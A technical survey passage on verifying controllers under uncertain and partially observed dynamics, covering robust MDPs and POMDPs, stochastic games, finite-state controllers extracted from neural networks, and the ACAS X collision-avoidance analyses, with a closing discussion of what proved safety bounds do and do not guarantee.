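A fixed environment chooses one transition function before the run and keeps it, while a changing environment may choose again at every step. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a delivery drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but constant probability, whereas wind changes the probabilities during the flight.

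If the state is visible and the set is (s, a)-rectangular, both environments give the same worst-case probability of reaching a target and the same worst-case expected reward. This is because the most harmful choice in a state is the same at every visit. Memoryless policies are sufficient in an ordinary MDP for the same reason.

With a deadline, an environment that can change its probabilities between visits to a state can make failure more likely than any fixed environment can, unless the state records the number of steps left. In the earlier four-step example, blocking the doorway only at the first arrival gave a crash probability of 0.153. A fixed environment must block it with the same probability at both arrivals, which gives a crash probability of at most 0.145.

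Fixed and changing environments can also have different worst cases when states share an unknown. The coin's worst case is 0.25 if the bias is fixed, but 0.81 if it may change between tosses. Grand-Clément proves a general version of this for discounted rewards. Against a changing environment whose choices can depend on the current state, any closed uncertainty set gives the same worst case as its rectangular version. This is because only the current state's probabilities affect the next move, and the environment can choose again when the run reaches another state.

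The environment can benefit from changing its choices over time, even if it learns the current state one step late. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a system moves between two rooms and earns 1 whenever it stays where it is. From either room, the next room is room 1 with the same unknown probability λ. For any fixed λ, the system stays put at least half of the time in the long run. An environment that alternates λ between 0 and 1 can make the system switch rooms at every step, so it earns nothing.

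The table compares the assumptions. The last column gives the cost of evaluating one policy for discounted rewards when the uncertainty set is convex.

| Assumption | Worst case for the coin | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate choice in each state, fixed or changing | 0.81 | polynomial time |
| Shared unknown, changing, environment sees the state | 0.81 | polynomial time |
| Shared unknown, fixed | 0.25 | NP-hard in general |

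A bound that holds when the environment can change the probabilities also holds when they are fixed, because keeping them fixed is one of the environment's options. Assuming that they can change is therefore safer, and it often makes the analysis easier. But the bound can be far too pessimistic for something like a dented blade, which affects every part of the flight in the same way.

### Finite sets of candidate models

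A modeller may have a short list of candidate models without knowing which is right. A multi-environment MDP represents this situation as a finite list of MDPs with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. One of these MDPs applies throughout the run.

Verification is easy in this case because every policy meets a limit on harm in every candidate exactly when each candidate passes the ordinary check. Ten candidates therefore need ten checks. Merging them into one interval MDP would require only one check, but it can overestimate the probability of harm. If the coin's bias is either 0.1 or 0.9, that probability is 0.09 in each candidate but 0.81 with the merged intervals.

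It is harder to find a single policy that works well in all candidate models without knowing which one applies. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. In one model, the first action always leads to a good state and the second to a bad one, and in the other model the results are reversed. A memoryless policy can guarantee a good result only half of the time, while a policy with memory can try one action, see the result, and choose correctly from then on. If the environment could switch models between rounds, this memory would not help.

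Such a policy faces a POMDP in which the hidden part of the state is the choice of model. Because this part never changes, some questions are easier than for general POMDPs. According to Suilen and colleagues, deciding whether some policy reaches a target with probability 1 in every candidate model is PSPACE-complete, compared with EXPTIME-complete for POMDPs. The problem remains PSPACE-complete for general temporal requirements, which make it undecidable for POMDPs.

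### What changes when the state is hidden

In a robust POMDP, the transition probabilities are uncertain and the controller sees only observations. Bovy and colleagues prove that the value can then depend on whether the environment keeps the probabilities fixed or changes them over time, even for (s, a)-rectangular sets.

Suppose an inspector has to tell sound machines from faulty ones. A sound machine's light flashes red and green in turn, starting with red. A faulty machine always returns to the same internal state between flashes, and its next flash is red with an unknown probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The inspector approves any machine whose first ten flashes match the sound machine's pattern. If the probability is fixed, a faulty machine passes with probability at most 0.5^10, about 0.001. If the environment can change the probability between flashes, it can alternate between 0.9 and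 0.1, and a faulty machine then passes with probability 0.9^10, about 0.35. In that case, the most harmful choice depends on what the inspector remembers as well as on the machine's state.

Rectangularity can also make observations reveal a secret. Suppose the four-digit lock has a light that flashes at random, with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 at each step. If this probability is the same for every code, the light gives no information about the code, and an attacker with three tries still succeeds with probability 3/10,000. But the code is part of the state, so a rectangular set allows a different flash probability for each code. In the worst case, an attacker who watches the light for long enough can identify the code with probability arbitrarily close to 1. An upper bound of almost 1 on the attacker's success probability would then result from the modelling assumption, not from a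 weakness of the lock.

The order in which the agent and the environment move also matters, even when the state is visible. In an example by Suilen and colleagues, an agent has two actions whose results depend on the same unknown probability, between 0.1 and 0.9. A high probability is bad for one action and a low probability is bad for the other. If the environment sees the action before choosing the probability, the agent can expect a reward of only 55. If the environment must choose first, its best choice is 0.5, and the agent can expect 75.

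*Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) translates robust POMDPs into games in which players may have different observations. It assumes a changing environment and an (s, a)-rectangular set of distributions whose corners are listed. After the agent takes an action, the environment picks a corner, and it can produce any other distribution in the set by choosing randomly between corners. The paper also translates games back into robust POMDPs. Both translations increase the size of the model only linearly, so algorithms and complexity results carry over in both directions.

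The next table gives some results for a controller that must succeed against every environment. In the last column, the environment sees the state but the controller does not.

| Question | State visible | State hidden from the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Can it avoid Bad with probability 1? | linear time | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can it reach a target with probability 1? | linear time | EXPTIME-complete |
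| Can it come arbitrarily close to probability 1 of reaching a target? | linear time | undecidable |
| Is the best guaranteed probability of reaching a target at least λ? | NP ∩ coNP | undecidable |

For a problem in NP ∩ coNP, both "yes" and "no" answers have proofs that can be checked in polynomial time. As of August 2026, no one knew whether any algorithm can answer the second question when the environment also has only a partial view.

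### Several candidate POMDPs

*Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) combines hidden states with a finite list of models. Its motivating example is protecting an endangered bird species when experts disagree about the dynamics and nobody can say how likely each is to be right. The goal is to find a single policy that earns the highest possible reward in whichever model is worst for it.

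Their method adds the identity of the model to the hidden state and lets the environment choose the initial belief. Suppose there are only two policies, A and B. A succeeds with probability 0.9 in model 1 and 0.3 in model 2, and B succeeds with probability 0.4 in model 1 and 0.8 in model 2. A alone therefore guarantees only 0.3, and B alone 0.4. Choosing A with probability 0.4 and B otherwise gives a success probability of 0.6 in both models. No mixture can guarantee more, because both policies succeed with probability 0.6 if the two models are equally likely.

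Even odds are therefore the worst initial belief, the one at which the best achievable value is lowest. The algorithm, AB-HSVI, combines heuristic search value iteration with linear programs to handle the choice of initial belief. Bovy and colleagues used it to compute robust policies for multi-environment versions of standard POMDP benchmarks. It takes more computing time than a naive method that ignores the worst case.

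### How much sensor error a policy tolerates

A designer may already have a policy but not know how accurate the sensors will be. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) looks for the largest deviation δ in the observation probabilities at which the policy's value stays above a threshold. One motivating example is ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system whose policy was computed with an approximate model of the sensors.

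In the Tiger problem, for example, suppose the agent listens twice at a time until both sounds in a pair agree, then opens the door they indicate is safe. If each sound is correct with probability q, the agent succeeds with probability q²/(q² + (1 − q)²). This is 0.97 for q = 0.85 and falls to 0.9 at q = 0.75, so the policy tolerates a deviation of 0.10 in q if it must succeed with probability at least 0.9.

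In general, a larger permitted deviation δ can only lower the worst-case value, so binary search can find the largest safe δ by computing the policy's worst-case value for each δ it tries. Kraske and colleagues represent the policy as a finite-state controller. If the sensor error may change during the run, the error only needs to depend on the controller's memory state rather than the full history. The worst-case value can then be computed on an interval Markov chain, and the search takes polynomial time. A fixed error is harder to handle because every visit to a state must use the same observation probabilities, and the search can take exponential time.

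Their programs handled models with tens of thousands of states. The proof of soundness requires exact value calculations, but the programs use near-optimal approximations, so a strict guarantee would need sound bounds at each step.

### Intervals from data

Intervals often come from repeated trials. If a robot makes n independent fast trips, Hoeffding's inequality says that the observed crash frequency differs from the true probability by ε or more with probability at most

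2 × e^(−2nε²).

For ε = 0.05 and an error probability of 1%, this requires 1,060 trips. If one trip in ten ends in a crash, the interval is 0.05 to 0.15, and the robot's worst-case crash probability in the corridor is 0.261 with 99% confidence, provided the other probabilities are known. Proving the limit of 0.2 requires the top of the interval to be at most 1/9, which takes about 21,500 trips at the same observed frequency.

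If several probabilities are estimates, all their intervals must be correct at the same time, and one simple way to ensure this with the required confidence is to divide the permitted error probability among them. With four estimated actions in the corridor, each interval may be wrong with probability 0.25%, which raises the requirement to 1,337 trials per action. The worst-case bound holds whenever the true model lies in the uncertainty set, so the bound is at least as likely to hold as the set is to contain the true model.

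The 99% refers to the data collection, not to the robot's runs. If many teams repeated the experiment, at most about one in a hundred would obtain a set that does not contain the true model. The calculation also assumes that conditions in the building match those in the trials. If the floor was dry in every trial, more trials on a dry floor would not show how the robot moves on a wet one.

Hoeffding's inequality is loose for rare events. After 1,000 trips without a crash, it gives an upper limit of about 0.05 on the crash probability at 99% confidence. A direct calculation lowers that limit to about 0.0046, because with any higher crash probability, a run of 1,000 safe trips would have a probability below 1%. No number of safe trips can prove that the crash probability is 0, so a requirement that harm must never happen needs an argument that does not rest on trial counts alone.

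### Sampling whole models

Separate intervals ignore dependencies between probabilities, such as those the shared wind creates in the drone example. Cubuktepe and colleagues preserve these dependencies with the scenario approach, which samples all the uncertain parameters together. They assume the parameters follow a probability distribution, which may be unknown as long as samples from it are available. Each sample, such as the weather on one recorded day, gives an ordinary MDP that a model checker can solve.

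In the simplest case, every sample meets the requirement. If the requirement failed on more than 1% of days, 459 independently sampled days would all pass with probability below 0.99^459, which is just under 1%. So 459 successes show, with 99% confidence, that the requirement holds on at least 99% of days. This calculation does not depend on the number of states or parameters. Cubuktepe and colleagues prove that the same is true of their own method, which also allows some samples to fail. In their experiments, a few thousand samples gave good bounds, and their drone model had 2,500 random parameters.

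This guarantee is weaker than a worst-case bound over an uncertainty set. It allows the requirement to fail on a small share of days, however badly, and it applies only if future days come from the same distribution as the samples. When the question is whether the drone can complete its mission, the result also allows a different policy for each day's weather, but a drone that cannot measure the weather before takeoff needs a single policy for all weather conditions.

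## Checking one controller against every environment

A designer usually controls the robot but not its surroundings. In the corridor, always going slow limits the crash probability to 0.0396 and the expected cost to 13.61, while always going fast limits them to 0.182 and 8.55. A bound over all policies gives only the worse value of each, 0.182 and 13.61, because it must hold for any controller the designer might install. These figures again exclude the wait action.

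The most harmful environment depends on the controller. For the fast robot, always blocking the doorway maximises both the crash probability and the cost. For the slow robot, constant blocking still maximises the cost, but a clear doorway is slightly more dangerous. A blockage forces another trip with probability 1/2, and that trip has a risk of 0.0392, so the risk from a blockage is 0.0196, compared with 0.02 for a clear passage. An engineer therefore has to find the worst environment separately for each controller.

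### The best controller as the solution of a game

A turn-based stochastic game has Bellman equations like those of an MDP, except that they take a minimum where the designer chooses and a maximum where the environment does. With c for the corridor and d for the doorway, the crash probabilities satisfy

c = min(0.1 + 0.9 d, 0.02 + 0.98 d)

d = max(0.02, 0.5 c).

The solution is c = 0.0396 and d = 0.02. Going fast would give 0.118 and a blockage would give 0.0198, so neither side gains by switching. The best controller goes slow, since that action attains the minimum.

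Condon's *The Complexity of Stochastic Games* (1992) shows that both sides in such games need only memoryless deterministic policies. This is why the threshold question for games lies in NP ∩ coNP. If some controller meets the threshold, that controller is the proof, since a linear program can find the worst environment for it in polynomial time. If none does, the proof is a single environment policy that keeps every controller from meeting the threshold, and a linear program can check it in the same way.

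Finding the controller is harder than checking it. The linear program for MDPs does not extend to games, because it would have to represent each maximum with lower bounds and each minimum with upper bounds, and no single objective makes both tight. As with robust MDPs, a polynomial-time algorithm for these games would also solve parity games in polynomial time. In practice, software uses value iteration, which may need exponentially many rounds.

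Some games are concurrent, meaning that both sides move at once. Suppose a robot and a person meet in a passage, each steps left or right, and they collide if they pick the same lane. If the robot always picks the same lane, an opponent who knows which one can make a collision certain. If it picks a lane at random, the probability of a collision is at most 1/2. The best controller in a concurrent game may therefore have to randomise. For each state, the model checker PRISM-games builds a table with a row for each of the controller's actions and a column for each of the opponent's, then solves a small linear program to find the best probabilities for the controller's actions.

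In January 2026, He and Parker extended PRISM-games to concurrent games with interval probabilities. Their method treats nature, which picks the probabilities, as an ally of the opponent. For every pair of actions, the program finds the worst distribution within the intervals and then solves the table as before. In a model of a radio user facing a jammer, the user can guarantee a 0.77 probability of sending messages in at least half of the time slots. If every probability may be off by 0.01, the guarantee falls to 0.71. Solving the interval versions took at most about twice as long as the exact ones, and the largest models had more than two million states.

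For requirements without a deadline, the program iterates until the values converge, but convergence alone is not a proof. A user who needs a proof can hold the returned controller fixed, which leaves an interval MDP to which the sound methods for MDPs apply.

### Environments that follow rules

A controller may be able to guarantee very little in a fully hostile environment. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that must swap opposite corners of a 2 × 2 grid. No fixed plan protects either agent if the other is trying to collide with it, but both arrive safely under a rule that allows only clockwise moves.

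The analysis assumes that every agent obeys the rule and follows a policy that would be optimal if it were alone. When several actions are equally good for an agent, it assumes the agent takes the most harmful one. The environment's remaining choices form an ordinary MDP, and solving it gives the worst outcome such agents can cause.

One experiment offers a choice between fast and slow moves, as in the corridor example. A fast move costs 1 but may slip into a neighbouring cell, a slow move costs 2 and never slips, and a collision costs 100. When fast moves succeeded 60% or 80% of the time and the agents drove in opposite lanes, a rule requiring every agent to move slowly lowered the cost that each could guarantee. When fast moves always succeeded, the rule only added cost. When agents swapped corners clockwise, the rule lowered the guaranteed cost on short grids but not on long ones. These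 guarantees apply to discounted costs and fail if even one agent breaks the rule.

### Combining a controller with the model

A controller with memory needs one more step before a model checker can analyse it. A finite-state controller has a finite set of memory nodes and a start node. In node n, after observation z, it takes the action γ(n, z) and moves to the node δ(n, z). Combining it with a POMDP gives the product, a finite Markov chain whose states are pairs of a model state and a memory node. Its probability of moving from (s, n) to (t, m) is

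P(s, γ(n, O(s)), t) if m = δ(n, O(s)), and 0 otherwise.

The product has at most one state for each pair of a model state and a node, so a program can compute the probability of reaching Bad in polynomial time. Finding a controller that meets a threshold is undecidable in general.

If the environment still has choices, the product is a finite MDP instead. Take a robot that goes slow on its first trip down the corridor and fast on every later one. It needs two nodes, "first" and "later", and switches to "later" as soon as it sets off. From the doorway onward, it faces the same situation as a robot that always goes fast, whose worst crash probability there is 1/11 and whose worst expected cost is 7.27. From the start, the limits are therefore

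0.02 + 0.98 × 1/11 = 0.109 and 4 + 0.98 × 7.27 = 11.13.

This controller meets both the 0.12 limit on crash probability and the budget of 12, which neither of the simple controllers can do.

In the product MDP, the environment's policy may depend on the hidden state and on the controller's memory. The resulting bound holds for any real environment, but it is pessimistic for one that cannot observe the controller's memory. All the certificates for finite MDPs apply unchanged to the product MDP.

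### Why finite memory is enough

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if some observation-based policy avoids Bad forever with probability above α, then some finite-state controller does too.

Their written proof has the controller wait for a belief from which it can stay safe with probability exactly 1. Such a belief may never occur. In the earlier example with the hidden states q1 and q2, a run that stays in q1 is safe forever, but the belief always leaves some probability on q2. The theorem still holds, because the sets that Bertrand and colleagues use to approximate the smallest probability repair the argument:

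1. Call a set of states safe if some policy can avoid Bad forever knowing only that the current state is in the set. This policy needs only finite memory, because it tracks which states are possible and not how likely they are.
2. By their argument, a run that avoids Bad forever eventually reaches, with probability 1 and under any policy, a belief that gives some safe set a probability of at least 1 − ε.
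3. Suppose that the original policy is safe with probability 0.8 and the threshold is 0.75. For ε = 0.01, there is a number of steps d within which such a belief occurs with probability at least 0.79.
4. The controller copies the original policy for up to d steps and switches to the policy for the safe set when it can. It is then safe with probability at least 0.79 × 0.99, about 0.78.

A program that checks every controller in order of size will therefore find a suitable one if one exists. If none exists, the program may run forever. The theorem gives no useful limit on the number of nodes, so a practical method needs a better way to pick candidates.

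### Learning a controller from a planner

Sampling planners choose good actions in large POMDPs by simulating possible futures, but they don't prove anything about the result. CPLUS, a method by Chakraborty and colleagues, uses a planner only to suggest actions and a model checker for the proof.

1. The program gives a reward of −1 for entering Bad and 0 otherwise, so that a standard planner, DESPOT, can return an action for any sequence of observations and actions.
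2. It records these actions in a table. Each row stands for a sequence of past observations, and each column for a possible continuation.
3. Rows with the same entries become one memory node, because the planner acts alike after both histories as far as the table shows. The nodes form a candidate controller.
4. Storm computes the candidate's exact probability of avoiding Bad. If it exceeds α, the program stops with a verified controller.
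5. Otherwise, Storm returns a finite set of paths into Bad that are too probable for the threshold to hold. The program looks for a point on these paths where the candidate and the planner choose different actions, adds a column that separates the two cases, and builds a new candidate.

In the grid example with coloured cells, the threshold is 0.7, so the probability of becoming unsafe can be at most 0.3. The first candidate has a single node and always moves right. It exceeds this limit because four successful moves take the robot off the grid, and that path alone has probability 0.9⁴, about 0.66. The extra column lets the program count moves, and its second candidate is the four-node controller that stays safe with probability 0.729.

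The planner uses a discount factor of 0.95. This would be unacceptable in a safety proof, but here it affects only which candidates the program tries. The method is guaranteed to finish if the planner's own policy needs only finite memory and exceeds the threshold by some margin. If the program finds no disagreement with the planner along the paths into Bad, it reports failure, even though a safe controller may exist.

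Chakraborty and colleagues compared CPLUS with Storm's belief exploration and with Paynt, a tool that searches through increasingly large controllers. Each run had a ten-minute limit.

| Benchmark | Threshold | CPLUS with DESPOT | Paynt | Storm's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five random 20 × 20 grids | 0.2 | all solved, 7 s on average | all solved, 0.01 s | 0 |
| The same grids | 0.5 | none solved | four solved, 0.01 s | 0 |
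| Hallway, 50 steps and a turn | 0.99 | 53 nodes, 139 s | no result | 1.00 |
| Four cards, one duplicated | 0.5 | 356 nodes, 225 s | no result | 0.56 |
| Five cards, one duplicated | 0.5 | no result | no result | 0.51 |

On the grids, Storm explored millions of beliefs but had no safe policy to follow where it stopped, so its guarantee was 0. Paynt works well there because a single memory node is usually enough. In the hallway, the robot has to count its steps, and the number of possible controllers grows too quickly for Paynt. CPLUS can handle both kinds of problem, but in each row of the results either Paynt or Storm did at least as well. It is best used as one of several tools run on the same problem. It can also compress another tool's result. In the four-card game, CPLUS needed 108 nodes when using suggestions from Storm, while Storm's own model had 2,526 beliefs.

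CPLUS becomes slow when there are many different observations, because each one adds rows and columns to the table. It needs a deadline for goals that the robot must reach, because without one a finite set of paths would not show that a candidate fails. It also assumes that the environment has no choices of its own; otherwise, step 4 would have to check an MDP instead of a Markov chain.

### Turning hidden states into an opponent

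An earlier approach does not use beliefs. In *Motion Planning under Partial Observability using Game-Based Abstraction* (2017), Winterer, Junges and colleagues consider a robot that has to cross a room without hitting a randomly moving vacuum cleaner. The robot always knows its own position, but it can see the cleaner only when the cleaner is within three cells and not hidden by an obstacle.

The method merges all states that look the same to the robot. At every step, an imaginary opponent chooses which of the merged states is the real one. This produces a turn-based game in which both players can observe the full state, so PRISM-games can solve it. The opponent can move the cleaner to any hidden position between steps, which gives it more power than the real cleaner has. A controller that succeeds with probability p in the game therefore succeeds with probability at least p in the POMDP.

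*Abstraction-based Model Checking of POMDPs in Motion Planning*, a companion paper by Winterer, Junges and colleagues, also reports how the controllers perform in the original model.

| Empty room | Best possible, from PRISM | Guaranteed by the game | Same controller in the POMDP | Full sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 0.9556 | 0.9556 | 0.9556 | 0.9556 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.9882 | 0.9740 | 0.9825 | 0.9882 |
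| 6 × 6 | out of memory | 0.9830 | 0.9933 | 0.9970 |
| 10 × 10 | out of memory | 0.9914 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |

On the 5 × 5 grid, PRISM's POMDP method took 176 seconds and the game took less than one. The game also gave a guarantee of 0.9921 for a 30 × 30 grid in about five minutes.

The imaginary opponent lowers the guarantee more in a narrow corridor, where it can repeatedly put the cleaner in the robot's way. The guarantee fell from 0.92 for a corridor 40 cells long to 0.83 for one of 100 cells. Remembering the cleaner's last known position for one step raised it to 0.98 at every length tested. The controller from the refined game can also use this memory, so the robot has to store the position.

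Fixing a blind spot can require changing the building instead. When two rooms were joined by a doorway, the robot could not see into the other room, and the guarantee was only 0.51. Adding two cameras at the doorway raised it to 0.998. The original building was not necessarily dangerous, because the low guarantee may have resulted from opponent moves that no real cleaner could make.

### Replacing a neural network with a finite controller

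Reinforcement learning can train neural networks to act in POMDPs that are too large for planners. A recurrent network's memory is a list of real numbers, so the product of the network and the model generally has infinitely many states. Simulation can estimate the network's success probability but cannot prove a bound on it.

In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) first train such a network, then build a small controller that imitates it. One of their two extraction methods trains another network whose memory can take only a few values, then reads off the controller by trying every combination of memory value and observation. Storm evaluates the product. The table compares the results with those of SAYNT, the tool for finite-state controllers mentioned earlier, after 30 minutes. Higher values are better.

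| Benchmark | States | SAYNT | Network, simulated | Extracted controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.9 | −48.2 | −48.7 |
| Intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The extracted controllers had only three nodes and lost little of the network's performance. They beat the planner SAYNT on the large models but not on Rocks, where SAYNT benefits from knowing the model. The guarantee applies only to the extracted controller, so the designer has to deploy that controller, not the network.

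The same group also looked for one controller that works in a whole family of POMDPs. After each round of training, Paynt finds the family member in which the current controller does worst, and the next round includes it. For a family of 3,200 drone models, the typical controller guaranteed a success probability of 0.59 in every member, compared with 0.01 for an earlier method. Training on randomly chosen members gave much worse guarantees. But the earlier method did better on the two families with the smallest models.

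### Verifying the network itself

Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, prove safety bounds for a network without replacing it. Their networks see the full state and have no memory, so the model is finite once the network is fixed, but it has far too many states to list. An action may have several possible transitions, each with its own probabilities, and an adversary chooses among them. The network is safe if the probability of reaching an unsafe state stays below a limit for every adversary and every permitted start state.

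Their method, policy predicate abstraction, is a form of abstraction refinement:

1. The program groups states by a list of predicates, which are conditions such as x + y ≤ 1. At first, the only predicate is the one that defines the unsafe states.
2. It adds a transition between groups if at least one state in the group allows it and the network picks that action there. A solver for logical and arithmetic constraints, extended to handle neural networks, answers this question without listing the states.
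3. It computes the largest probability of reaching an unsafe group. The grouped model includes everything that can happen under the network, so a value within the limit is a proof.
4. Otherwise, it collects the most probable unsafe paths until their total exceeds the limit, and checks whether they can really occur.
5. If they cannot, it adds predicates that rule out the false alarm and starts again.

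A false alarm can arise because a path is impossible in the real system, or because the network would choose a different action somewhere along it. It can also arise when the paths are all possible, but not from the same start state. Suppose the limit is 0.3 and two paths have probability 0.2 each. Together they exceed the limit, but if one requires x = 1 at the start and the other requires x = 5, no start state has a risk above 0.2. The program then adds a predicate that separates the two start states.

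The procedure always ends in principle, because the state space is finite and each false alarm splits some group. The program can repeat it with different limits to narrow the upper and lower bounds on the true worst-case probability. Vinzent and colleagues tested this on block stacking, a sliding-tile puzzle and a delivery truck that may drop packages. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and each run had at most 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

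| Task | Neurons per layer | Proved range of the worst-case probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 seconds |
| 4 blocks | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 2.1 hours |
| 6 blocks | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 4.0 hours |
| 8 blocks | 32 | 0.95 to 1 | 8.7 hours |
| Tile puzzle | 32 | 0.1 to 1 | limit reached |
| Delivery truck | 16 | 0.1 to 1 | limit reached |

The program finished on 16 of 32 problems. In ten of those, it proved that the network reaches an unsafe state with probability at least 0.95 in the worst case. The lowest upper bound for any network was 0.19, so the experiments show that the method can measure risk, but it did not prove any network very safe.

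General model checkers did far worse. Vinzent and colleagues translated the networks into the input languages of Storm, PRISM, Modest, ePMC and PET, in some cases rounding the networks' numbers. Storm solved one six-block problem in 180 seconds, while the specialised method took less than 80. In every other case, the general tools ran out of time or memory.

The specialised method has trouble with networks that discard inapplicable actions before choosing one, a common way to simplify training. It reached the limits on nine of the 13 problems with such a filter. The filter makes the network's choice harder to express as constraints and often leads to counterexamples with tens of thousands of improbable paths.

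The method also requires integer variables with a fixed range, and linear conditions and updates. Vinzent and colleagues leave continuous variables to future work. Their method does not cover networks with memory that act on partial observations, and the method of Hudák and colleagues covers those only by replacing the network. When the environment also has open choices, a designer can still extract a finite-state controller and check its product with the model as an MDP, if the product is small enough to build.

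## What a proved bound does and does not tell the user of a planner

Simulating a planner is usually easier than proving a bound on it, but ruling out rare failures takes many runs. By the calculation used for the robot's 1,000 safe trips, supporting a failure rate below one in a million with 95% confidence takes about 3 million independent runs without a failure. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, and infer that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. A car that averages one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of passing this test.

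The evidence also covers only the environment behaviour that the tester sampled. If the doorway is always clear in the simulation, 3 million runs of the fast robot will put its crash probability within about 0.0004 of 0.118, but no number of further runs will reveal the 0.182 that constant blocking causes. Dalrymple and colleagues note that other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars, and the miles already driven would then be weak evidence about the future. A tester can instead search for harmful environment behaviour, as *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) does with reinforcement learning, but a search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists.

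Simulation has one clear advantage, which is that it can run the real software with detailed physics. A proof usually needs a simpler model.

### Two analyses of aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS X tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. It looks up its advice in a table that its designers computed from an MDP. The standards body RTCA accepted it in September 2018 as the successor to TCAS, the system then in use.

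Von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked an early version of this system. Their model starts 40 seconds before the two aircraft reach the same horizontal position and moves in one-second steps. A state records the height difference, both climb rates, the last advice and whether the pilot is following it. A pilot who has not yet responded to a new instruction to climb or descend begins to follow it with probability 1/6 each second. The bad outcome is a height difference of at most 100 feet when the aircraft's horizontal positions coincide. Since every run lasts 40 steps, 40 rounds of value iteration give the model's exact probabilities, apart from rounding.

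From the worst starting state, the probability of a near collision is 6.92 × 10^-4. When the pilot reacts at once, the highest probability is 2.30 × 10^-8, about 30,000 times lower, so almost all the risk comes from late reactions. A simulator would need to run about 43 million encounters with prompt pilots, on average, to produce one near collision.

The analysis showed that a finer table computed with the same penalties caused more near collisions, because the optimiser used the extra detail to issue fewer alerts. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou therefore advised the designers to retune the penalties for each table and to refine the height steps before the climb rates. One of their retuned tables reduced the average probability of a near collision from 2.90 × 10^-4 to 2.31 × 10^-4.

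The figures of 6.92 × 10^-4 and 2.30 × 10^-8 are worst cases over starting states only, because the intruder's climb rate changes at random. In the most likely near collision with a prompt pilot, the intruder first climbs faster and then slows its climb at the wrong moment. The analysts found it encouraging that a collision requires such complicated behaviour. But if the intruder's climb rate were an open choice, a policy could produce this behaviour every time.

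The grid of heights and climb rates adds another error. For the original table, the average probability of a near collision was 4.85 × 10^-4 on a coarse grid and 2.90 × 10^-4 on a fine one. Simulating 38.8 million encounters without a grid gave a range of 2.48 × 10^-4 to 2.58 × 10^-4. The coarse grid overestimated the risk here, but it is not guaranteed to do so in general. A later study, *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (2016), also checked its findings against more detailed simulations.

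*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) treats the intruder as an opponent. It models the flight paths with differential equations and uses no probabilities. Its theorems give conditions under which the pilot always has a manoeuvre that prevents a near collision, whatever the intruder does within set limits. Earlier proofs had assumed that the intruder flies straight. The theorems describe safe regions, and an instruction is safe if every permitted way of following it keeps the aircraft inside one. They do not cover the table itself, which would require checking at least half a trillion cases.

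Neither analysis gives a bound for a slow pilot facing a hostile intruder. The probabilistic one allows for slow pilots but assumes that the intruder behaves randomly, while the game has a hostile intruder but assumes that the pilot follows the advice.

*Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) surveys other uses, including pacemakers, satellites and spacecraft designs. For an airbag system, analysts checked two designs against the relevant safety standards and traced the causes of the violations. In a security study, the attacker's best policy was an unexpected sequence of requests that reveals a bank card's PIN.

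### From the bound to the system

A proved bound is a theorem about a model. To conclude that the real system is safe enough, the user has to accept five further premises:

1. The model contains every choice the environment can make.
2. The bad states cover the harms that matter.
3. A limit on a probability or an average is the right kind of requirement.
4. The limit is strict enough for the number of times the system will run.
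5. The worst case still leaves room for useful plans.

Errors in the probabilities or in the checker can also break the argument, but uncertainty sets and certificates address those directly.

### What the model leaves out

The main objection in Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and the physical world is not one. For instance, engineers verified the software of the Perseverance Mars lander, but that proof covered bugs in the code, not defective transistors or the success of the landing. The corridor model has similar gaps because it has no action for pushing the robot over.

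The best reply is that a model can be right without being exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a contributor to that proposal, recommends models that include everything that may happen and leave the details open. Open choices serve this purpose, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest them for human behaviour, which is too complex to predict accurately. The model allows a set of behaviours for each person, and the proof has to cover them all.

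A monitor can add protection by detecting events that the model rules out and switching to a cautious backup controller. In one such design, the proof only has to show that the main controller keeps the system in states from which the backup can recover. This works if the backup can reach a safe state. A robot can often do so by stopping, which isn't an option for an aircraft in flight.

Suppose that at each step, whatever has happened before, something outside the model occurs with probability at most ε. Over n steps, this remaining risk adds at most nε to the proved limit on harm. For a mission of 1,000 steps with ε = 10^-6, it adds at most 0.001.

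Supporting that value of ε with 95% confidence takes about 3 million steps without a surprise, or 3,000 missions. But 3,000 missions with no failures would support a failure rate below 0.001 even without a proof. The proof also covers sequences of choices that never occurred in those missions, provided that each step resembles steps the testers saw.

### What counts as bad

ACAS X shows how a requirement can miss a problem. Its designers penalised near collisions and sudden reversals of advice. In a plot of the table, von Essen and Giannakopoulou noticed a region where the system gives no advice even though a collision is seconds away, and this silence could mislead the pilot. They wrote a separate requirement for this case and found that the probability of it occurring is at most 0.3% from any starting state. They also found that the penalties did not directly discourage an alert that stops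 and then starts again.

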